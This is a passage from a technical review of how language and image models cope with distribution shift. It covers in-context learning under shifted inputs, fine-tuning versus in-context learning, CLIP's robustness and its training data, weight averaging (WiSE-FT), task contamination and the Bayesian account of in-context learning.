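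With many demonstrations, order and wording mattered less. Shuffling the demonstrations left GPT-4o's overall average at 48%, although drawing a new random set for every question lowered it to 43%. De Wynter also replaced the task description with random words. With 100 demonstrations, this nonsense prompt reached 80% on parity, as high as the best ordinary prompt. A meaningful instruction still made a large difference on Hamiltonian path, where the best ordinary prompt reached 89% and the best nonsense prompt 68%.

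### How far accuracy fell

A small random generator produced the inputs for each task. To create a shift, de Wynter changed the generator's probabilities by up to 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85 for the test inputs and kept the original probabilities for the demonstrations. For each model and type of prompt, the slope of a straight line fitted to the accuracy at these five levels shows how accuracy changes as the shift grows.

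| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Mixtral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 ± 0.4 |
| With task description | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.4 |
| With program code | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.6 |
| With optimised instruction | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Chain of thought | −0.6 | −2.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.4 ± 1.9 |

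De Wynter does not give a unit for the slope, but the standard deviations reported with the accuracies are consistent with percentage points per level of shift. If so, the overall average slope of −0.6 corresponds to a drop of about 2.4 points between the unshifted inputs and the most shifted ones. Adding demonstrations had a much larger effect, as each increase in their number, such as from 10 to 20, raised accuracy by about 5 points on average.

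The loss with chain-of-thought prompts is larger, at 5.6 points, but GPT-4o accounts for nearly half of the total. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points, while the other three models lost about 4 on average. The ± 1.9 is a standard deviation, so it shows that the size of the decline varied a great deal, not that the average decline could easily be zero by chance. The four models' averages are too close together to produce a standard deviation of 1.9, so the decline must also have varied across tasks, and accuracy probably rose with the shift in some cases.

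Some of the decline may also come from the length of the test inputs rather than their mismatch with the demonstrations. The shifted inputs were much longer in several tasks. In string reversal, which had the steepest decline of any task, the average length grew from 86 characters to 567. Long strings are harder to reverse whatever the demonstrations look like. Separating the two effects would require testing the same long strings with equally long demonstrations, and the study does not include that comparison.

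Chain-of-thought prompts were also at a disadvantage because de Wynter limited the models' answers to 1,024 tokens. The worked examples for pattern matching use a few short sentences, or roughly 20 tokens, for each character. The average unshifted string has 40 characters and therefore needs about 800 tokens, but at the highest level of shift the average string has 179 characters and needs about 3,600. A model that imitated the examples on such a string would reach the limit before giving its answer, and unreadable answers counted as wrong.

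The study's check on scoring is consistent with this explanation. Leaving out unreadable answers raised the average accuracy of chain-of-thought prompts from 46% to 56% and made their sensitivity to shift hard to see. Like the formatting errors discussed earlier, an unreadable answer is weak evidence that the model learned the wrong rule.

### Whether this counts as learning

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but that it is not a robust mechanism for it. The argument rests on a strict definition, adapted from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner f has learned a task if, for a dataset E drawn from any distribution Q over the possible inputs,

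Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. A model whose accuracy depends on how closely the test inputs resemble the demonstrations does not meet this condition.

Standard PAC theory requires a learner to cope with any distribution, but it assumes that the training examples and test inputs come from the same one. De Wynter sets a harder requirement by allowing them to differ, and very few methods can guarantee a low error rate on inputs unlike any they have seen. The study compared the language models with decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and small neural networks on five of the tasks. These conventional methods had 2,000 training examples and still lost accuracy under shift on every task except parity, so if such losses mean that in-context learning is not a robust mechanism, the same is true of these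 methods.

The accuracies on two related tasks support the same conclusion as the slopes. Pattern matching and maze solving both belong to the class of problems that can be solved by a machine that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. A learner with a general method for such problems should do well on both, but the best average accuracies were 94% on pattern matching and 63% on maze solving. De Wynter also takes the success of nonsense instructions as a sign that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt but not the relationships between features of the data.

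The gap between the tasks is good evidence that in-context learning has limited breadth, but the gap was present without any shift. The success of nonsense instructions can also support the opposite conclusion. A model that reaches 80% on parity with a gibberish instruction must be getting the rule from the demonstrations, as a learner should.

De Wynter attributes the weakness to autoregression, the process of generating text one token at a time. Reasoning models also generate text this way, but De Wynter excluded them because users cannot control their chain of thought. He expects them to do better on these tasks but remain brittle under distribution shift, which has not been tested. The results support only the narrower claim that four models from 2023 and 2024 lost a few points of accuracy on artificial inputs that differed from their demonstrations, and lost more when they had to write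 out their reasoning. De Wynter also advises caution in applying the results to natural language.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Studying which wrong answer a model gives can reveal more than measuring how far its accuracy drops. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave models eight demonstrations that fitted two different rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers.

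In one task, the model turns a statement such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into a yes/no question, "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" It could do this by following the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, or by using a shortcut, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The shifted test set contains sentences such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The correct question starts with "Haven't", but the shortcut produces "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?" A model that relies entirely on the shortcut would score 100% on sentences like the demonstrations and 0% on the shifted ones.

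Eight of the ten models learned to transform sentences like those in the demonstrations, but their accuracy on shifted sentences varied widely. Size did not explain the differences. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama clearly outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on forming questions. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, the best was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on a large amount of source code. Mueller and colleagues conclude that training on code helps. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of code, because their version of CodeLlama had also received instruction tuning and OpenAI has disclosed little about how its models differ.

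Further training on human feedback may make models less accurate on sentences that do not resemble the examples in the prompt. Text-davinci-003, which had received such training, did at least as well as other GPT-3.5 models on sentences that resembled the examples. On sentences that did not, it did consistently worse than models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Mueller and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

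They also tried chain-of-thought prompts that spelled out the grammatical structure of each sentence. In the question task, these tended to raise accuracy on familiar sentences but not on shifted ones. In a second task, changing verbs from the past tense to the present, reasoning written as Python code lowered accuracy on shifted sentences but not on familiar ones. This supports de Wynter's suspicion that worked examples can tie a model to the kind of input they show, and the evidence is easier to interpret because the sentences stay short. However, each test had only 100 sentences, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

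The English rule and the shortcut both fitted all eight demonstrations, so a model that used the shortcut went wrong only by failing to apply its knowledge of English. One demonstration with a sentence like the one about the zebras would have ruled out the shortcut, which is a practical reason to include unusual cases in a prompt.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

The alternative to putting labelled examples in the prompt is to fine-tune the model on them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that many comparisons of the two methods used different models or unequal numbers of examples. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) was an early attempt at a fair comparison. Mosbach and colleagues used the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and equal numbers of examples for both methods, and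 tested them on datasets designed to be challenging. They found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to new domains. Overall, the two methods generalised similarly, and the results for both varied greatly with model size and the number of examples.

Ghosh and colleagues invented grammars that generate strings of digits or other tokens, to avoid testing models on data they had seen in pretraining. They taught these artificial languages to 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, then used AUC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well each model's probabilities separated new valid strings from strings with a single error. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. In-context learning with up to 32 strings averaged between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the model family. Fine-tuning usually did better even with the same number of strings. Bertsch and colleagues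 also found that fine-tuning could overtake in-context learning on ordinary classification tasks, even when the prompt was very long, though it needed more data.

Fine-tuning lost this advantage when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar. Both methods performed about equally and did well only on the language closest to the original. Changing the grammar changes which strings are valid, so this is a task shift, and the training strings give no information about the new rules. It would be reasonable for a model that had mastered the original language to reject strings from a distant one, so the result is weak evidence about covariate shift. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better to out-of-distribution data.

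Changing the symbols affected in-context learning more. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that are very rare in pretraining data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning did worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning performance varied much less. The demonstrations and test strings matched each other, so the relevant shift was between both and the pretraining data.

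Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a clear advantage for in-context learning over fine-tuning, but they used facts instead of labelled examples. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented statements, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and asked questions that required a simple inference. For example, the model should conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp.

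The difference was largest on descriptions of fictional celebrities. In the fine-tuning data, some names appeared only before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…". The test gave a description and four names to choose from. Accuracy was close to perfect with all the statements in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that it had seen after a description in training, so its score reflects a strong bias toward those names as well as missing knowledge.

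In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on reversed comparisons between nonsense words, but a large one on syllogisms, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. In a richer set of facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, in-context learning was barely better than fine-tuning.

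Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods by having a language model draw inferences from the statements in its prompt, such as rephrasings, reversals and links between documents, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved fine-tuning, which in many cases then worked better than in-context learning. The combined method takes more computation during training, but the statements no longer have to be in every prompt.

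## Zero-shot performance on shifted images, and the role of similar training data

Image classification researchers usually distinguish a lack of robustness from harder test data by comparing a model with others that are equally accurate on ordinary data, typically ImageNet photographs. Other test sets introduce a covariate shift by showing the same kinds of object in different forms, such as sketches.

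### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. On most shifted sets, accuracy rose predictably with accuracy on ImageNet, so a high score on new images might only mean that a model was a better classifier in general. For each shifted set, they therefore fitted a line to 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training and measured how far other models lay above it. The effective robustness of a model f is

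ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues fitted the line on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

Suppose the line for some shifted test set predicts that a model's odds of classifying an image correctly are half its odds on the original test set. The table applies this line to two models whose accuracies come from an example by Taori and colleagues.

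| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Odds of a correct answer | 4 | 9 |
| Odds predicted under shift | 2 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy predicted under shift | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Actual accuracy under shift | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness (points) | +8.3 | −5.8 |

Model Q is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but Model P is more robust.

Effective robustness can rise even when a model gets worse. Suppose a model lies exactly on this line, with 90% standard accuracy and 81.8% shifted accuracy, and is then made to answer half the questions at random. With 1,000 classes, random answers are almost never right, so the accuracies drop to about 45% and 40.9%. The line predicts only 29.0% shifted accuracy for a model with 45% standard accuracy, so effective robustness has risen from 0 to 11.9 points, although the model is worse on both sets. For this reason, Taori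 and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy, which here is −40.9 points.

In 2020, few methods seemed to give image classifiers effective robustness on naturally occurring shifts. Techniques that protected against artificial changes, such as added noise, mostly gave none. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it didn't help consistently. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from Google lost 0.2.

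### CLIP and a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy

CLIP made a much larger difference. Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet itself.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected as for ImageNet | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures | 37.7 | 88.9 |
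| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, so the line predicts roughly the same shifted accuracy for both, and the gaps between the columns are differences in effective robustness. The gaps are 35 points on sketches, 40 on ObjectNet and 51 on renditions. The 74-point gap on ImageNet-A is less informative, because its makers chose photographs that a model closely related to ResNet-101 had misclassified. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so CLIP's 88.9% on renditions doesn't mean that it recognises art better than photographs.

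OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model, likened ordinary classifiers to a student who has studied only the questions from past exams. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet, so it could not have learned the quirks of that dataset. But the page also reports that CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the pretraining data did not cover, which suggests that the good results may instead have come from pretraining data that covered sketches and paintings.

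Later open models kept most of the advantage, but their relative strengths across test sets differed. In LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, the larger of two models scored 80.1% on ImageNet, 68.9% on sketches and 92.1% on renditions, all higher than the original CLIP's scores. On ImageNet-A it scored 69.3%, about eight points below the original. Its input images were smaller than those of OpenAI's best model, 224 pixels wide instead of 336, which may account for some of the shortfall.

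### The effect of the class descriptions

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so its success alone did not show which difference was responsible. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the class descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption. They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

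Fang and colleagues tested whether class descriptions explain CLIP's robustness by running one trained model with more than a hundred variants of them. The variants used between 1 and 80 templates, different sources of class names and up to four synonyms per class, and some surrounded the class name with random words. The wording substantially affected accuracy. Some variants also increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random answers would have done. Averaging over many descriptions therefore makes CLIP more accurate but does not explain its robustness.

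The wording of class names matters under shift when the categories change. YouTube-BB, a set of video frames, has the class "person", which ImageNet lacks. A fixed ImageNet classifier has only the narrower classes "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", so testers count any of these as "person". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Radford and colleagues found that giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised accuracy by 26.9 points on YouTube-BB, 8.3 on another video set and 2.3 on ObjectNet. It made no difference on the four sets that already used ImageNet's names.

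CLIP's answer also depends on the list of classes, because it has to choose one of them. When OpenAI gave CLIP a list of demographic labels and words such as "criminal" and "animal", it put about 32.3% of images of people aged 20 or under in the offensive categories. Adding the class "child" reduced this to about 8.7%.

### Captions or images?

To separate the effect of captions from that of the images, Fang and colleagues trained two networks on the same images, one with captions, as in CLIP, and the other with class labels. They used 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, for which they had recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, much less than that of OpenAI's model. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

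These networks were weak. The best one trained on the original captions reached 31.5% on ImageNet and about 3% on sketches, so the experiment could miss a benefit that appears only in stronger models. A second experiment removed most of the language from a setting where CLIP was already robust. Fang and colleagues trained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same images with full captions.

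The contrastive objective did not explain the robustness either, since networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive methods showed little or none. The remaining explanation was the mix of training images. Captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied web images without paying people to label them.

*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) addresses the same question and, as its title indicates, is more favourable to captions. The claim that captions contribute almost nothing is therefore less certain than the claim that the images matter a great deal. Two CLIP models with the same architecture support the second claim. One was trained on OpenAI's data and the other on LAION-400M, a public set of web images. Their ImageNet accuracy is nearly equal, at 63.4% and 62.9% respectively, but the LAION model is seven points better on sketches and ten points worse on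 ImageNet-A.

### Removing images that resemble the test

Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the images was responsible. The least impressive explanation would be that web data contain near copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly classifying about 35% of those with no close counterpart there and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

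They tested the explanation by retraining CLIP without the similar images. They started with 201 million images, combining ImageNet's training set with a deduplicated version of LAION. For each test sketch, they then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet training photograph was.

This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts about 14% on sketches for an ordinary ImageNet classifier with that score, so CLIP's effective robustness was still about 31 points. A similar deletion for renditions lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near copies therefore explain only a few points of CLIP's performance.

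Deleting the images closest to a sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training data, such as those of cats and chairs. The model could learn from these how drawings represent objects. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) returned to this problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions were still renditions.

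They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of about 57 million images each. The table shows average percentage accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

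Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The natural-only set also lacked the ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements. Their absence cannot be the main reason for the difference, because the mixture in the last row lacked them too and did slightly better than the random sample.

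The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent if CLIP needs training images in the same style as a test image, but not close copies of it. Natural images also help, as models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as the models trained on unfiltered LAION data. Exposure to art therefore cannot explain CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet. One possible explanation is that web photographs show objects from more angles and in more settings than ImageNet does, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this by removing such photographs. They used a fairly small model. They expected the result to hold for larger training sets because it had been stable over the sizes they could test.

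### How often a concept appears

A model may also have seen the style but not the object. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, from 27 test tasks. To count how often a concept occurred in a pretraining set, they searched the captions for its name and ran an image tagger on the pictures. They counted an image-text pair only if both matched. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

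Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of matching pairs and a and b depend on the model and the task. If b were 8 points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept would add 8 points to accuracy, and another 8 points would take 10,000 examples. This is what the title means by "exponential data".

Concepts that appear often in the training data are also more likely to have training images that closely match the test images. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues took a set of 200 million training images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation between accuracy and concept frequency remained. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

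More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the pretraining sets, and mostly the same ones were rare in each set. To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues collected about 130,000 images of 290 of them, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored lower on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

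Frequency predicts performance well, but the study does not isolate it as the cause. A wormsnake is rare online and easy to mistake for other snakes, so some rare concepts may be harder for reasons unrelated to their frequency. The main graphs plot averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, which hides how much performance varies between individual concepts. A stronger test would add or remove images of particular concepts and retrain the model, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions.

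### Why adapting CLIP can make it less robust

People often train CLIP further on labelled examples to raise its accuracy on one kind of image. Radford and colleagues tried a mild version of this, leaving the image encoder unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its output with ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 4.7 on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

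A model trained on ImageNet can learn any cue that predicts ImageNet's labels. If most lemons in the training photographs lie in a bowl, the model may treat the bowl as evidence for "lemon", which doesn't help it recognise a pencil drawing of a lemon on a blank page. Zero-shot CLIP cannot learn cues peculiar to ImageNet, though it can still learn misleading cues from web data. Radford and colleagues raised this explanation but were not confident that it accounted for the losses. They also found that robustness fell as the amount of labelled data grew. A classifier trained on 16 images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust than zero-shot CLIP.

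Full fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder, lowers accuracy more. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%, while training only the final layer reduced it to 72.6%. The larger loss suggests that full fine-tuning also alters features useful for drawings and unusual photographs.

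A developer who chooses training settings by ImageNet accuracy alone can miss the damage. In one comparison of two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images.

### Averaging the original and adapted weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It takes the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, and those of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, and combines them one by one:

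θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

With α = 0.5, a weight that is 0.40 in the original model and 0.60 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.50. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of those models. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Final layer trained | Fully fine-tuned | WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
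| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model, which here combines the zero-shot model with the fully fine-tuned one, was the most accurate on every set. However, its effective robustness is probably lower than the zero-shot model's. It is 10 points more accurate on ImageNet but only 3.5 points more accurate under shift, and ordinary classifiers that gain 10 points on ImageNet usually gain more than 3.5 under shift.

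When only the final layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores that the two models give each class, so this case shows most clearly why the method works. Suppose the image is a sketch of a lemon. The zero-shot model gives "lemon" a score of 9 and "tennis ball" 4, while the adapted model, which is less confident on sketches, gives them 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5, so the combined model correctly chooses "lemon". Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in real data. The two models tended to make different mistakes, and the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted sets, while the adapted model was more confident on ImageNet.

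The same argument doesn't apply to a fully fine-tuned network, because its output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives accuracy no better than guessing. But the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between their weights. The paper left open why this happens.

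WiSE-FT also helped on six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places. It raised accuracy on the shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by at most 0.3 points. An α of 0.5 was close to the best value in most tests, but finding the best value for a particular shift would require labelled data from that shift.

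Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies their method to language models that solve mathematics problems. Longer fine-tuning made a model's first attempt more accurate but its attempts less varied. Averaging the weights of early and late versions of the model preserved both accuracy and variety. This trade-off is related, but it involves the variety of solutions rather than accuracy on shifted data.

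### Task contamination in language models

Language models raise the same question about similar training data. If a model's training text contains a benchmark's test questions with their answers, the score partly measures memory. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) studies a less obvious problem, in which the training text contains other labelled examples of the task. A model trained on hundreds of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" has already seen examples of the task, even if the prompt contains no demonstrations and the test reviews are new.

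Most developers do not publish their training data, so Li and Flanigan used release dates to judge whether a model could have seen a dataset in training. They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before collection of the model's training data ended, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. They checked how often a model beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

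Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, in both zero-shot and few-shot use. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

The newer tasks might just have been harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and found almost no correlation between fine-tuned models' accuracy and a dataset's release year (R² = 0.001). This check is useful but incomplete, because fine-tuning teaches a model the conventions of a task, which a zero-shot model has to know or guess. Some of the newer datasets cover specialised material, such as legal wills, and could be harder for a zero-shot model even if they are no harder for a fine-tuned one.

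From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, two versions of GPT-3, average accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. This change is harder to explain by the tasks alone. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised accuracy on both groups of datasets.

Li and Flanigan also looked for direct evidence using Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instruction data small enough to search. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of sentiment classification in the style of the SST-2 film reviews, and the model's accuracy on that task was 14.6 points higher than LLaMA's. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples, so instruction tuning can produce large gains in other ways.

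In another test, models turned questions into database queries. Models that more often reproduced the dataset's reference query word for word were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.88. Li and Flanigan treat exact reproduction as a sign of memorization. However, a reproduced reference query also counts as a correct answer, so the two measures would correlate somewhat even without memorization.

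A model may have seen examples of a task even if the dataset was released after the model's training data was collected. Later versions of GPT-3 did well on one such dataset, about statements by the US central bank. Its creators had experimented with GPT-3 before publishing, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used the submitted examples to update its models.

Contamination matters when people use a benchmark score to predict how a model will perform on a task that was not in its training data. It is not a problem for someone who only wants film reviews classified, since examples seen in training are a legitimate source of skill. The poor results on new tasks come from models released between 2020 and 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers can repeat the comparison of older and newer tasks for any model whose training cutoff is public.

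## In-context learning explained as inference about a hidden task

If pretraining covers many tasks, a prompt may only need to indicate which one the user wants. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a mathematical theory, in which a model weighs the tasks it learned in pretraining by how well each fits the prompt, much as a reader can tell after a few lines whether a text is a recipe or a biography.

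### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues assume that every pretraining document has a hidden concept that determines how the text unfolds. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. They describe such documents with a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states (here "name", "nationality" and "occupation") in which each state produces a token and the next state depends only on the current one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states.

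To predict the next word of a document well, a model has to infer the document's concept from the words so far. It can make the same inference from a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". These lines fit the biography concept, which makes "Polish" a likely continuation, even though nobody trained the model to learn from demonstrations.

The prediction is an average over concepts c:

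p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt).

The weights come from Bayes' rule,

p(c | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | c) × p(c),

where p(c), the prior, is how common the concept is in pretraining, and p(prompt | c) is how probable the prompt would be as a document with that concept. The resulting weight p(c | prompt) is the concept's posterior probability.

A model that has learned the exact probabilities of its pretraining text would make these predictions without representing any concepts explicitly. Xie and colleagues assume such a model, so their theorem is about the data and would apply to any architecture that learned those probabilities exactly.

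### A worked example

Suppose that task A labels reviews by sentiment and has a prior of 0.9, while task B labels a review "positive" if it mentions money and has a prior of 0.1. Each demonstration is a complaint about money with the label "positive", such as "Not worth the price of a ticket." That label has a probability of 0.8 under task B and 0.2 under task A, so each demonstration is four times likelier under B. After n demonstrations, the odds of B against A are

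(0.1 / 0.9) × 4ⁿ.

The test review is another complaint about money. The model's probability for "positive" is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the probabilities of the two tasks.

| Demonstrations | Usual format: probability of task B | Usual format: probability of "positive" | Odd format: probability of task B | Odd format: probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
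| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Suppose, for illustration, that each demonstration in the odd format comes with a separator that is twice as common in task A's documents as in task B's, which halves the ratio from four to two. The model then still answers "negative" after three demonstrations, and it needs six to reach the 0.88 that it reaches after three in the usual format.

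The prior also matters. If task B never occurred in pretraining, its prior would be zero, and no number of demonstrations could raise it.

### When the evidence outweighs the format

A few-shot prompt is an unnatural document. In a real biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" seldom follows "German", and every join between two demonstrations adds an improbable step of this kind. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference succeeds anyway if each demonstration contains enough evidence. For the correct concept θ* and every other concept θ, they require

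Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim,

where the sum runs over the k tokens of a demonstration. KL_j, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that token j provides for θ* over θ, measured as a difference in log probability. The two terms on the right are bounds on the errors due to starting each example abruptly and to the separator.

In the worked example, each demonstration adds ln 4 = 1.39 of evidence for task B and its odd format subtracts ln 2 = 0.69, so the total still favours task B. If the format subtracted more than 1.39, each new demonstration would make task A more probable and the answer worse.

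When the condition holds, the model's answer approaches the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. The theorem also requires that the correct concept occurs in pretraining and that no separator is much more likely under one concept than under another. It doesn't specify how many demonstrations are enough.

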